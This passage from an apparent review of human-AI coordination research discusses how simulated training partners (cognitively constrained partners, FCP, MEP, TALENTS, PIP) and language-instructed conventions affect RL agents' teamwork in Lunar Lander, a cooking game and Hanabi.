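Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) also make simulated partners more human-like without using human recordings. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* gives the partners slower reactions and less precise perception. Each partner receives information roughly 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a control, and then needs 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. The ranges come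 from research on human physiology, and each partner has its own values within them.

The task is Lunar Lander, with one player controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. In a pilot, 20 people flew the craft alone, and the researchers compared their play with the simulated partners' on 22 features. The limited partners differed from people by 4.12 and ordinary agents differed from people by 7.41, on a scale where two random halves of the human group differed by 1.19. The limited partners held down the side thrusters for about as long as people did, but they corrected tilt in 131 milliseconds, compared with 286 for people, and varied less from one another in how long they held the main engine.

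The researchers then trained agents with 45 limited partners and compared them with agents trained by other methods. The new agents averaged 203 with unfamiliar limited partners and 267 with other kinds of partner, while FCP agents averaged 280 with the kind of partner they had trained with and 233 with other kinds. This contrast is partly because the limited partners were the hardest for every agent. The new agents did no better or worse than FCP agents with partners that neither had trained with.

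No study has yet tested these agents with human partners. Simmons and colleagues plan to do so with 100 people, and to check whether rankings from cross-play predict rankings with people. Neither player can land the craft alone, so even a good result would not show whether such agents accept help they don't need.

### What better partners can repair

In the kitchen game, better partners can help the agent by making its forecasts more accurate and by leaving onions for it to collect. If the forecasts become accurate enough, a coordination drive is unnecessary.

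The make-up of the population matters, though. Suppose it has three partners, who pass in 30, 70 and 100 percent of rounds. An agent that can't tell them apart earns 6.67 on average by relying on all of them, slightly more than the 6 it would earn by working alone. An agent that recognises each one works alone when paired with the first and relies on the other two, for an average of 7.67. TALENTS and PIP aim for this gain from recognising partners.

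Practising more with difficult partners can teach an agent to work alone if it doesn't recognise which partners are difficult. If MEP's ranking gives the three partners one half, one third and one sixth of the games, the average pass rate falls from 67 to 55 percent. Relying on every partner then earns 5.5, which is less than the agent earns by working alone. FCP's beginners could have a similar effect, because an untrained partner rarely passes anything useful and an agent earns more by managing without one. The beginners may partly explain why FCP agents used almost none of people's offers in Counter Circuit, although no experiment has isolated their effect.

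Self-play partners may also have learned to cook alone. If so, even a large population of them will rarely offer help, and the agent will get little practice at using it. A human proxy would be more likely to offer help if it imitated people well in kitchens where passing is optional.

Frozen partners also share a limitation of human proxies, since they never learn to pass more often to an agent that collects their onions.

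Even with perfect training partners, an agent could not predict the actions of a person who passes onions at random. If the agent is trained on task reward, it would also have no reason to take an onion that saves no time, even when the person would like to contribute.

#### The problem of choosing a convention

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, also object that training many partners takes a lot of computation, and that the population may still miss the conventions people find natural. In their example, Alice can see which of five balls are worth a point, but Bob can't. She says a number, and he picks a ball or ends the game. Most people would expect Bob to pick the ball she names, but reinforcement learning can settle on any of a huge number of codes. An agent prepared for all of them would still need many games to work out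 which one its human partner was using, and the person might change codes during those games.

Their solution is to tell the agent the convention in words. A language model estimates how well each action a fits the instruction, as a probability p(a), and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log p(a)

where Q is the usual estimate of future task reward and λ is a weight. In Hanabi, different instructions produced equally strong agents with different styles, and people coordinated significantly better with an agent when they knew its instruction. This makes the agent's choices easier for the person to predict, which few of the other methods attempt.

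### Scores and preferences

In most of these studies, people preferred the agents they scored highest with, so it is hard to tell whether they liked the teamwork or the result. Strouse and colleagues asked participants after every two games which of their last two partners they preferred, and FCP led on both preference and score. In the PIP study, PIP also led on both. The TALENTS study was a slight exception, since TALENTS scored higher than GAMMA with no reported gain in fluency or trust.

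McKee and colleagues had already found that people's preferences depend on more than the score, so even if training with better partners raises an agent's score, people may not want to work with it again.

These ratings also don't show whether an agent used people's help. Recording offers of help the agent didn't use, alongside score and preference, would show whether people mind being ignored.

### Combining partners with a coordination drive

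Biswas and colleagues have already combined the two approaches. They took methods that all train agents with varied partners and retrained them with a reward for constructive interdependence. The reward raised interdependence, so varied partners alone had left room for more cooperation. But the experiment doesn't show whether the reward would have worked as well without varied partners.

A fair comparison would need four groups of agents, trained with copies of themselves or with a varied population, and with or without the bonus. Each approach should also get the same amount of training. FCP trains 32 partners before the main agent, so if each run took equally long, it would need 33 runs in total. An agent with a bonus could learn in one run, but the designer might use the other 32 to find a good weight for the bonus. The agents could then play with people in Counter Circuit, where counting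 unused offers would show whether either approach had made them more likely to accept help.

Another combination would give the bonus to the training partners instead of the agent. In the first stage, partners would earn extra reward for leaving onions within the other cook's reach. In the second, the agent would train with these partners and be rewarded only for soup. It would often be offered onions but would learn to take them only when doing so increased its reward. The preference partners in the TALENTS study are similar, since their rewards already include terms for events in the kitchen. The population would still need some partners who never pass onions, and the agent would need to recognise them. Otherwise, it might learn to wait at the counter for onions that a real person doesn't intend to bring.
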